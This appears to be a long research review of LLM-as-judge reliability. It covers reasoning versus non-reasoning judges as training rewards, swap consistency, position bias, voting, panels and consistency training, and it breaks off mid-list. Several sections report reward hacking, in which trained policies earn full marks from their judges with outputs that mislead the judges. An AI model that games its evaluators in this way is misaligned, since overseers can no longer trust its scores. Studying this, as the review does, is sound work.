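Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning judges work better when models are trained against them. They used a single reference model, gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, both to supply the scores that smaller judges learned from and to evaluate the policies trained against those judges.

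The reference scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, which went up to 8B because of their cost, first learned to imitate the reference's chains of thought and scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

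r = −1 if the judge gives no valid score
r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81 otherwise

Here ŝ is the judge's score, s is the reference's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error (9²). If the reference gives an answer 7, a judge earns 1 for a 7, 0.99 for a 6, 0.89 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 0. Squaring penalises a large miss far more than a small one, and any valid score earns more than an unreadable reply. This stage mainly improved formatting, reducing the share of malformed judge outputs from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

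The researchers then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the reward for each answer was the judge's probability-weighted average score. Finally, the reference scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the reference almost equally well on held-out answers. Liu and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, between the 4B reasoning judge at 85.9 and the 8B one at 89.3.

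Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually received the full 9 points from their own judge, but their scores from the reference peaked and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the 14B judge, the researchers also penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried stopped the decline.

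Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also received nearly full marks from their own judges, but their scores from the reference kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge, the smallest, reached a higher peak reference score than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart, but their scores then declined too.

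### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned and what they received:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' scores from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | peak, then fall |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | similar reward hacking |
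| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied low-effort chains | 79.9 | more severe hacking than at medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied medium-effort chains | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| Reasoning, 4B, copied high-effort chains | 85.9 | keep rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied high-effort chains | 89.3 | keep rising |

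The judge with the highest agreement on the held-out test led to reward hacking, while a 4B judge that scored almost four points lower did not. Two 4B reasoning judges, only one of which had copied the reference's reasoning chains, differed by less than one point, yet the policies trained against them had opposite outcomes. A developer choosing a judge by these scores would have had little warning of either result.

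Copying the reasoning chains was essential. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone did no better in policy training than judges that didn't reason. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on also produced only limited improvement, so the fine-tuned version succeeded because it was trained on the reference.

The rubric experiment tested whether a non-reasoning judge could benefit from the reference's thinking in another form. The reference wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each request, and the judge read it before scoring. The rubrics raised the untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but after fine-tuning they added only two points and did not prevent reward hacking. A rubric written in advance describes what a good answer needs, but it can't assess a particular answer as a chain of thought does.

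8B judges were trained on reasoning chains that the reference model wrote at low, medium or high effort. These judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per chain. Training against the higher-effort judges produced better policies, and this benefit was larger than the small gain in swap consistency on SAGE. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples, so chain length may not explain the whole difference.

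Reasoning and non-reasoning judges showed the same contrast when they compared answers in pairs. The fine-tuned 8B judges matched the reference judge's choice on 94.8% of pairs with reasoning and 90.0% without. In training, each answer's reward was its share of wins against the other answers to the same prompt. The policy trained on the reasoning judge scored well with the reference judge, while the one trained on the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. Eight answers per prompt form 28 pairs, and training took roughly six times as long as with pointwise scores, so the researchers tried pairwise training only on a small scale.

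### Gains under a fallible reference

Much of the gain from training against reasoning judges came from outputs that misled judges, including the reference judge and GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. Rising scores from the reference judge are therefore poor evidence that the answers improved.

The copied reasoning may explain both results. A non-reasoning judge makes errors that the reference doesn't share, so the reference gives lower ratings to a policy that exploits them. A judge that has learned the reference's way of reasoning may also have learned its weaknesses, which would let a policy exploit both judges at once. If so, the reasoning judges predicted the reference's judgments well, even on unusual answers. That is useful if the reference is reliable, but the study didn't use human preferences as its standard, so it can't show which policies people would prefer.

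The reasoning judges also received far more information. For each training answer, they got a whole chain of thought from the reference, often hundreds of tokens long, while the non-reasoning judges got a single digit. The judges trained only by reinforcement learning failed, which suggests that this information mattered more than reasoning itself.

Training the judge on reasons written by people may also help. Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, trained one policy with a judge that had learned annotators' reasons and another with a judge that had learned only their verdicts. The first policy scored 69% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, and the second scored 62%. But a language model also judges that benchmark, so the gain needs confirmation from human readers.

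### The opposite ranking with a non-reasoning reference

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that training against a 4B judge produced a better policy when the judge gave only its answer than when it reasoned. It repeated the comparison across eight combinations of judge and policy size, with short-story writing as the task. The reference judge was a Qwen3-32B model that gave verdicts without reasoning. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

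Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6B to 14B on a fixed test against this reference. But policies trained on answer-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of the eight combinations. The average lead was 126 rating points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained on answer-only judges.

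More training could make a judge more accurate but less useful. A 4B reasoning judge that matched the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps produced a stronger policy than the same judge after 300 steps, when it matched on 82.3%. The paper's mathematics shows how this is possible. The policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and an update makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Let Δ be how far training has already shifted the policy towards the answer the reference prefers, measured in log-probability, and let β be a constant that sets the strength of the preference signal. The loss is −log sigmoid(βΔ) if the judge agrees with the reference and −log sigmoid(−βΔ) if it doesn't. The gradients, which determine the direction and size of the update, differ by

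gradient with the wrong verdict − gradient with the right verdict = β · gradient of Δ

Some wrong verdicts distort the policy more than others because the gradient of Δ varies from pair to pair, but accuracy weights all wrong verdicts equally. The judge's consistency also matters, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Two equally accurate judges can therefore produce different training pairs for the policy.

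This study doesn't establish that answer-only judges are better for creative writing. A different judge, Qwen3-235B, preferred stories from the policies trained against answer-only judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. When the judge and policy were both 4B models, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line, so a high rating did not mean varied writing. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and the researchers suggest that an answer-only reference may share preferences with answer-only judges.

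The two studies are easier to reconcile if a judge's similarity to its reference matters more than whether it reasons. Liu and colleagues' successful judges learned to copy the reasoning chains of their reference. The reasoning judges in the story experiment had a reference that didn't reason, and they were trained only with reinforcement learning, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. Neither study had human readers compare the resulting policies, so it's still unknown which kind of judge trains the policy people prefer.

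## Is a consistent judge a good judge?

Among general-purpose models, the most consistent judges also tend to be the most accurate. But accuracy still has to be tested separately, because a judge with a fixed bias can be perfectly consistent and wrong. A judge that often flips on close pairs can also still rank texts well when they differ widely in quality.

### Do inconsistent judges make more errors?

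Feng and colleagues treat TOV, the smallest number of verdicts that must change to give a valid ranking, as a lower bound on the number of errors a judge makes. The actual number can be far higher. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer has a TOV of zero, even though many of its verdicts may be wrong.

They therefore also checked whether inconsistency and error rise together. For the thirteen judges in SAGE, they compared two measures of inconsistency with error rates on pairs whose better answer was known. One benchmark was the adversarial part of LLMBar, which sets a correct answer against one that is only superficially attractive. The rank correlations were:

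| Benchmark | Flips and errors | Order violations (TOV) and errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench 2, 599 questions | 0.890 | 0.879 |

These correlations are strong, but their size is uncertain because they come from only thirteen models. A measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value between about 0.45 and 0.94. General ability could also explain the link by itself, if more capable models both flip their verdicts less often and make fewer mistakes. In that case, making a judge more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate.

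The link between consistency and accuracy is weaker in a larger group of newer judges. The figures Norman and colleagues published for 21 judges imply a rank correlation of about 0.61 between low position bias on MT-Bench and agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4-mini is a clear exception, with one of the smallest position biases but one of the lowest JudgeBench scores.

A judge can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before its verdict on MT-Bench, its accuracy rose by 13 points, but it produced slightly more intransitive triads.

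A judge that is consistent in one way may be inconsistent in another. Feng and colleagues had each judge score answers separately, then checked whether it also preferred the higher-scoring answer in a direct comparison. On the hard set, Llama-3.1-8B's scores and comparisons matched on 40.3% of pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro's on only 32.5%, although Gemini changed its verdict less than half as often when the answers swapped places. Across the thirteen judges, those that changed their verdicts less often after a swap were, if anything, less consistent between scoring and comparing.

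### Why some flips cost little

In September 2026, Brocai and Becker objected that an overall flip rate gives every pair the same weight. Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives A a probability of sigmoid(Δ) of beating B, where Δ is the gap in strength between them. B's probability of winning is sigmoid(−Δ), and the logarithms of the two differ by exactly Δ:

ln sigmoid(Δ) − ln sigmoid(−Δ) = ln((1 + e^Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))) = ln(e^Δ) = Δ

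Reversing a verdict therefore changes its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, by Δ:

| Gap Δ | Chance that the better answer wins | Change in log-likelihood if the verdict reverses | Chance that two independent verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 3 | 9% |

A judge that follows this model has no position bias, but it contradicts itself on half of its closest pairs. The model predicts these contradictions, so they are weak evidence about the judge's quality. A wrong verdict at a gap of 3 is much stronger evidence that the judge has misjudged one of the answers.

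Log-likelihood measures how surprising a verdict is, not how much it damages the ranking. If every answer is compared with every other answer once, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by their number of wins. Any reversed verdict then moves one win from one answer to the other, however large the gap between them, so the damage to the ranking depends on whether the errors cancel.

Suppose the true ranking of five answers is A, B, C, D, E. One judge gets all four neighbouring pairs wrong. Another judge gets four more distant pairs wrong, namely A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E. Both are right on six pairs out of ten, but they produce very different rankings:

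| Answer | Wins with no errors | Wins with errors on neighbouring pairs | Wins with errors on distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the errors fall on neighbouring pairs, C wrongly loses to D but wrongly beats B, so its number of wins stays the same. Errors on distant pairs always move wins from strong answers to weak ones, so the judge that makes them ranks D first and B last.

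Brocai and Becker found the same effect in a simulation. They drew the strengths of the texts from a normal distribution and sampled human verdicts from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then built judges that matched exactly 60% of those verdicts and differed only in which verdicts they contradicted. The more the disagreements fell on pairs far apart in strength, the less the judge's ranking resembled the true one.

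The effect was smaller when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with the human. It also shrank as agreement rose above 60%, since every judge then came close to the true ranking. GPT-4 already agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in 2023, so the argument applies most to weaker judges and harder tasks.

### Flips and rankings on school texts

Brocai and Becker then checked how well their six small judges ranked the school texts and student essays. Teachers had compared the school texts, from a collection called CLEAR, for ease of understanding. Human raters had marked the essays, from ASAP 2.0, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives each judge's swap consistency and the rank correlation between its ranking and the human one:

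| Judge | CLEAR, all pairs | CLEAR, closest quarter | CLEAR, furthest quarter | CLEAR, ranking | ASAP, all pairs | ASAP, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 | 34% | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 | 79% | 0.677 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 | 78% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 | 83% | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 | 73% | 0.674 |
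| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 | 84% | 0.735 |

Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its CLEAR verdicts when the two texts swapped places, while GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%, yet the two models ranked the texts about equally well. Nearly all of Gemma-3-4B's flips favoured whichever text came first. These flips counted as ties, and the remaining verdicts were enough for a rough ranking. The larger Gemma model produced the best ranking on CLEAR despite having the second-lowest consistency.

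To see which measure best predicted a good ranking, Brocai and Becker treated each judge on each collection as one data point:

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap consistency, far pairs | 0.897 |
| Swap consistency, all pairs | 0.559 |
| Swap consistency, close pairs | 0.245 |
| Share of intransitive triads | −0.608 |

Only the result for far pairs was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But there are only 12 data points, two from each judge. The correlation of 0.559 for all pairs is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.86, a range that includes the 0.80 Feng and colleagues found on LLMBar. The experiment shows that flips on far pairs are informative but leaves open whether the overall flip rate is useful.

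The setting also favours the argument, because two hundred school texts vary much more than several answers from one capable model, and Brocai and Becker chose small judges partly because larger ones score close to the maximum on these collections. The essay marks are also coarse. Both texts have the same mark in 28% of pairs, although leaving those pairs out did not change the far-pair correlation.

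The two groups' results differ less than their conclusions. Feng and colleagues used SAGE's easy set, which consists mostly of far pairs, for the comparison with LLMBar. Brocai and Becker's account predicts a strong link between flips on that set and errors.

### Consistent and wrong

In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts on every run, with a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, with one position winning about 69% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was the third lowest. It would look like one of the best judges if it were tested only by repetition, without also swapping the order of the answers to check for position bias.

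A swap test doesn't work on a judge that scores each answer alone. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers and Qwen on 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340, although the humans agreed closely with one another. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average. The gap between repeatability and accuracy is very large, though a current judge would probably do better, since both judges are old and small and all the answers came from a very weak model.

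The clearest example with stronger writers comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compared stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models, though most of its judges did not reason. The study used 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written by a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same company. Seven students of English and psychology picked the better story in each pair without knowing which model wrote it.

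The automatic judge combined five setups of Llama and Qwen models. It scored each story separately on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. The story with the higher average won, so the verdicts couldn't depend on the order of the stories or form a cycle.

| Reasoning model against non-reasoning model | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's verdicts for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
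| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The same contrast appeared in the votes on individual qualities. Readers favoured the reasoning model in 58.0% of those votes, while the five judge setups favoured it in 87.4% to 98.8% of the pairs they did not call a tie.

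The readers agreed with one another barely more often than chance, so many pairs had no clear winner. A judge that must choose could reasonably favour GPT-5 every time if most readers lean slightly towards it, so these figures don't mean that the judge was wrong on nearly half of the pairs. The DeepSeek result is harder to defend, because the judge's overall preference matched the majority of readers on only 30% of those 20 pairs. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, but the judge preferred R1's.

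Style explains part of the bias. Stories with shorter sentences received higher engagement scores (the correlation between sentence length and engagement was −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost equal length, so something else must have favoured R1.

Before using the judge, the researchers checked it on 97 older stories that varied much more in quality. They set aside a fifth of the stories for examples in the judge's prompts. On the rest, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.644 with human ratings, close to Gemma-3-4B's 0.676 on CLEAR. Brocai and Becker offer the CLEAR result as evidence that an inconsistent judge can be useful. A judge can therefore rank a varied collection moderately well and still have a strong bias on close pairs.

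Agreement among several judges, like one judge's agreement with itself, doesn't show that their verdicts are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges of legal reasoning agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the humans' average. Some of that shortfall comes from the humans, who agreed so little that their average is mostly noise. Even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

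*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied models answering questions rather than judging pairs. Agreement among a model's own samples predicted correct answers only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. On the science test GPQA, that model's samples agreed strongly on 77% of results, but almost half of those were wrong.

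### When close pairs matter

A developer checking whether a large model beats a much smaller one can ignore many flips on close pairs, but three common uses of judges depend on those pairs.

One case is picking the best of several answers from the same model, where all the pairs are close and the ability to separate good texts from bad ones helps little. SAGE's hard set simulates this case, and its difficulty doesn't come from the style of the model that wrote the answers. Qwen3-4B flipped on 38.8% of pairs when Gemini wrote them and 38.6% when Qwen3-235B did. A single wrong choice between near-equal answers does little harm, but a system that makes thousands of such choices gains almost nothing from a judge that guesses.

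Training repeats the choice even more often. If a judge is right on 60% of close pairs, 100 verdicts push the policy in the right direction 60 times and in the wrong direction 40 times, a net gain of 20. At 80% accuracy the net gain is 60, so the less accurate judge provides a third as much signal. Random errors like these slow training. A consistent error does more harm because it pushes every update the same way. A policy trained on the story judge's scores could learn to write shorter sentences whether or not readers liked them.

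The third use is ranking models of nearly equal quality, a case that Brocai and Becker expect to matter more as judges improve. Say one model gives the better answer to 52% of questions, and the judge is right 75% of the time whichever model is better. The better model then wins 51% of the verdicts:

0.52 · 0.75 + 0.48 · 0.25 = 0.51

Random errors have halved the stronger model's lead, so the developer needs about 9,600 questions instead of 2,400 to distinguish the models. But more questions can't correct a bias. If a preference for short sentences moves 2% of the verdicts to the weaker model, that model wins the comparison no matter how many questions the developer adds.

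### Tests that could settle the dispute

If inconsistency is a general sign of error, judges that flip more on close pairs should also produce worse rankings, even among judges equally consistent on far pairs. But on Brocai and Becker's account, flips on close pairs should add almost no information about the ranking.

Testing this requires several dozen judges, including current frontier models, and pairs of answers to ordinary user requests, with quality gaps ranging from small to large. To measure those gaps, many people would have to compare each pair, and the share who prefer each answer would show how close the two are. Brocai and Becker point out that nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement between annotators tracks the gap in quality, so the same people would also need to rank whole sets of answers as a check.

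Comparing different judges can't show whether making a judge more consistent improves it. Researchers would have to make one judge flip less often when the order of a pair is swapped, then measure which verdicts replace the flips. *J4R* provides partial evidence from pairs with a correct answer. With its training method, the judge flipped less and got more pairs right in both orders, but it also got more wrong in both. Nobody has published the same breakdown for close pairs on matters of taste.

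The deciding test of a judge that supplies rewards is the quality of the policy trained on them. Researchers could train the same model against two judges that are equally accurate when responses differ clearly in quality but flip at different rates when responses are close, then have human readers compare the trained models' outputs. Training against a third judge that rarely flips but has a known bias would show whether consistent errors do more damage than random ones.

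## How can verdicts be made steadier, and at what cost?

A fixed rubric, a second verdict with the answers swapped, and repeated votes each reduce one source of inconsistency, but none of them corrects errors the judge makes on every run. Training can make verdicts steadier without using more compute per verdict, but it can also make the judge worse at tasks it wasn't trained on.

### One rubric per question

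Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair, so that a judge's criteria would not shift between pairs. If the rubric for the ocean question calls for exactly two animals, the extra animals count against the long list in every comparison.

The reductions of 16.1% in flips and 11.0% in ranking violations (TOV) are relative, so a judge that flipped on 40% of pairs would still flip on about 34%. The judge can still weigh the criteria differently from one pair to the next, and if the rubric rewards length, the judge will reward length more consistently.

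Rubrics are cheap. With six answers per question, one rubric serves 30 verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues found that reading a rubric raised the computation per verdict by about a quarter to a third for Qwen3-4B. They wrote one rubric for each subset of RewardBench instead of one per question, and measured accuracy:

| RewardBench section | Direct verdict | With rubric | Repeated direct verdicts | Thinking |
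|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 68.9% | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 96.1% |
| Relative computation | 1 | 1.2–1.3 | 3 | 1.5–2.5 |

Safety was the only area where the rubric beat thinking. The safety rubrics described what a correct refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. These are matters of policy that a judge can't work out by itself. In mathematics, a judge with a rubric still has to do the calculation.

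### Judging both orders

Running each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and every flip recorded as a tie leaves the developer without a winner. Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens on a sample of 1,120 answer pairs:

| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | Calls per pair with a winner, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 3.6 |
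| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 2.7 |

The last column shows two calls divided by the share of pairs on which the verdicts agreed. With Llama, a developer pays for two calls on every pair and gets a winner on less than a quarter of them. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders produces more winners, but it helps less with judges that reason first because of sharpening.

The price of a second call depends on the judge. Feng and colleagues estimate that all 19,500 verdicts in a SAGE run cost less than $7 with a cheap commercial model, or under 0.04 cents each. They estimate that human annotators would cost about $82,000 for the same work, or $4.20 per verdict. Five votes in each order on 1,000 pairs would cost about $3 to $73 at the prices of the language-model judges in Lukassen and colleagues (2026).

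### Repeated votes

Majority voting runs the same prompt several times and keeps the most common verdict. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a majority of k votes (with k odd) is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k runs. With three votes and p = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, for a total of 64.8%. The same formula gives:

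| One run right | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |

Voting makes the verdict more repeatable in all four rows, but less accurate in the last two. If a judge usually picks the wrong answer because it is longer, voting makes the verdict favor that answer even more often.

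*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found both effects when gpt-oss-120b checked the work of coding agents against yes-or-no requirements. On 80.2% of the requirements, most of the judge's nine runs were right, and voting brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because the study grouped the requirements by whether most of those same nine runs were right. But the 10.5% means that about nine in ten single runs were wrong on these requirements, so the errors were mostly not random.

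More votes also bring diminishing returns. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority of about three votes matched the majority of 50 runs 90% of the time, but reaching 95% took 11 votes. The study recommends 10 to 20 votes where confidence matters. These figures measure repeatability, not accuracy, because the study compares the votes with the judge's own majority verdict.

### Voting or reasoning for the same money

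In Jayarao and colleagues' results, thinking helped more than repeating short verdicts. On Chat Hard pairs, repeated verdicts added 1.6 points for three times the computation of one direct verdict, while thinking added 18.7 points for less than twice the computation. In mathematics and code, repeated verdicts added 0.7 points and thinking added 19.0. Repeating a direct verdict probably won't catch a calculation error that the first run missed.

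Short reasoning with many votes did much better against long reasoning. Xu and colleagues, who developed the linked-order training method, gave their 7B judge as many votes as it could produce with the computation a larger judge uses for one verdict. They estimated computation as model size times tokens written. The 7B judge writes about 270 tokens per verdict, and with a single vote it was right in both orders on 56.9% of JudgeBench pairs.

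| Larger judge | Tokens per verdict | Right in both orders | Votes from the 7B judge | 7B judge with those votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-32B | 213 | 54.6% | 4 | 62.0% |
| RM-R1-14B | 1,622 | 46.9% | 12 | 64.5% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 395 | 48.6% | 15 | 64.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | 1,792 | 54.3% | 30 | 64.9% |

Voting added 8 points to the 7B judge, most of them in the first few votes, so a longer chain isn't always the best use of extra computation. But this doesn't show that short reasoning is generally better than long reasoning, because the 7B judge was specially trained for such pairs and beat RM-R1-32B even without voting.

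### Panels and debates

A panel takes votes from different models, which may make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three and compared each with its best member:

| Panel and set | Best member's flips | Panel's flips | Change in TOV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models, easy set | 7.2% | 6.7% | −6% |
| Strong models, hard set | 25.0% | 24.5% | −4% |
| Weaker models, easy set | 13.3% | 11.6% | −15% |
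| Weaker models, hard set | 41.5% | 40.0% | −2% |

The panels helped most on the easy set. On the close pairs of the hard set, where judges need the most help, neither panel improved either measure by more than about 4%. On the hard set, a single strong model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, flipped its verdicts far less often than the panel of weaker models (25.0% against 40.0%).

Shared errors limit what a panel can add. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

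effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had a correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.206, or about 4.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 on a labelling task, so its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

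Treating the votes as independent can also make a difference between models look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a statistically significant result 79% of the time when it counted every vote separately, but 52% when it counted each pair once.

A panel can do worse than its best members. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 23 pairs of systems for which people had at least a modest preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reproduced the human preference on 22 of the pairs, with only 25 verdicts per pair. More verdicts don't help when a judge consistently favours the system people liked less. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs at every number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. A majority vote of all five judges in the study failed on three.

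Debate between copies of one model usually made verdicts less consistent. Feng and colleagues used ChatEval, in which copies of a model take roles such as critic and scientist and discuss the answers before the verdict. Qwen3-4B's flip rate rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the way the copies exchanged arguments did not bring the flip rate below its level without debate.

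The exception was Qwen3-30B on the hard set, where debate cut flips from 64.9% to 51.8%. But the 64.9% comes from a prompt that asked only for a verdict. When the same model also explained its verdict, it flipped on 41.3% of those pairs, so a plain explanation led to fewer flips than debate and took less computation.

Discussion between different models may be less harmful. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels of models on finding faulty steps in chains of reasoning. In four of six panels, discussion was more accurate than combining every fault the models reported, and in the other two it was less accurate. Most of the benefit came from pooling the models' separate judgments. The task has checkable errors, so the result may not extend to preferences.

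### Training for consistency

Training requires extra work once, during development, instead of for every verdict. Xu and colleagues' linked-order method raised CompassJudger-7B's swap consistency on JudgeBench from 68.9% to 81.1%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%. Training on both orders without linking them took twice as long and reached 77.7% consistency, with 51.7% of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

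The judge improved on reasoning tasks, but its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers. Its accuracy on summaries rose from 64.2% to 66.9%. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge, accuracy rose on all three.

In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues trained their pairwise judge on both orders of each pair, but their pointwise judge was still more consistent. Both kinds improved when the researchers combined several samples. The judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the candidate answers against it. This may also help with consistency, since the reference answer gives the judge a point of comparison that doesn't depend on which candidate comes first.

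*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's agreement with itself as the training signal. The judge writes eight chains of thought about a pair of answers, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favors the first answer or +1 if it favors the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds of training, and the sign of the total becomes the new label.

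Suppose five of the eight chains pick the first answer, which gives an average of −0.25, but earlier labels average +0.5. The total is +0.25, so the new label is the second answer, against the current majority. Two rewards then apply:

- **Verdict:** a chain earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the total is exactly zero, the pair has no label and no chain earns anything.
- **Critique:** a chain with the labelled verdict earns another 0.1 if its text is among the closest in meaning to the other chains.

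The earlier labels stop one unusual round from reversing the training signal. Without them, an 8B judge's average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 3.2 points. The critique reward discourages the judge from reaching the same verdict for a different reason each time.

On average, ConsistRM beat ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels by 1.5%, according to Liang and colleagues. Their results for four base models show gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The effect on position bias was larger, as the results for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench show:

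| Training | Accuracy, one order | Right in both orders | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 69.7% | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 17% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 12% |

The flip rate in the last column is twice the difference between the other two columns. This assumes that the one-order test places the answers at random, so a verdict that flips with the order is right half of the time. ConsistRM made the judge's verdicts less dependent on order than human labels did, but hardly more accurate in a single order. It also shortened the judge's average reply on RewardBench by 11%.

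Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to select the training pairs, removing those on which all eight chains already matched the human label. The method also has the same weakness as voting. If the judge is usually wrong about a pair, its majority verdict becomes the training label, and training reinforces the mistake.

### Reasoning only about uncertain pairs

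A combined system reserves reasoning for pairs on which a quick verdict is uncertain. In the single Qwen3 model that Wu and colleagues trained for this, reasoning starts only if two measures of confidence in the first token are both low:

- **Margin:** the difference between the probabilities of A and B.
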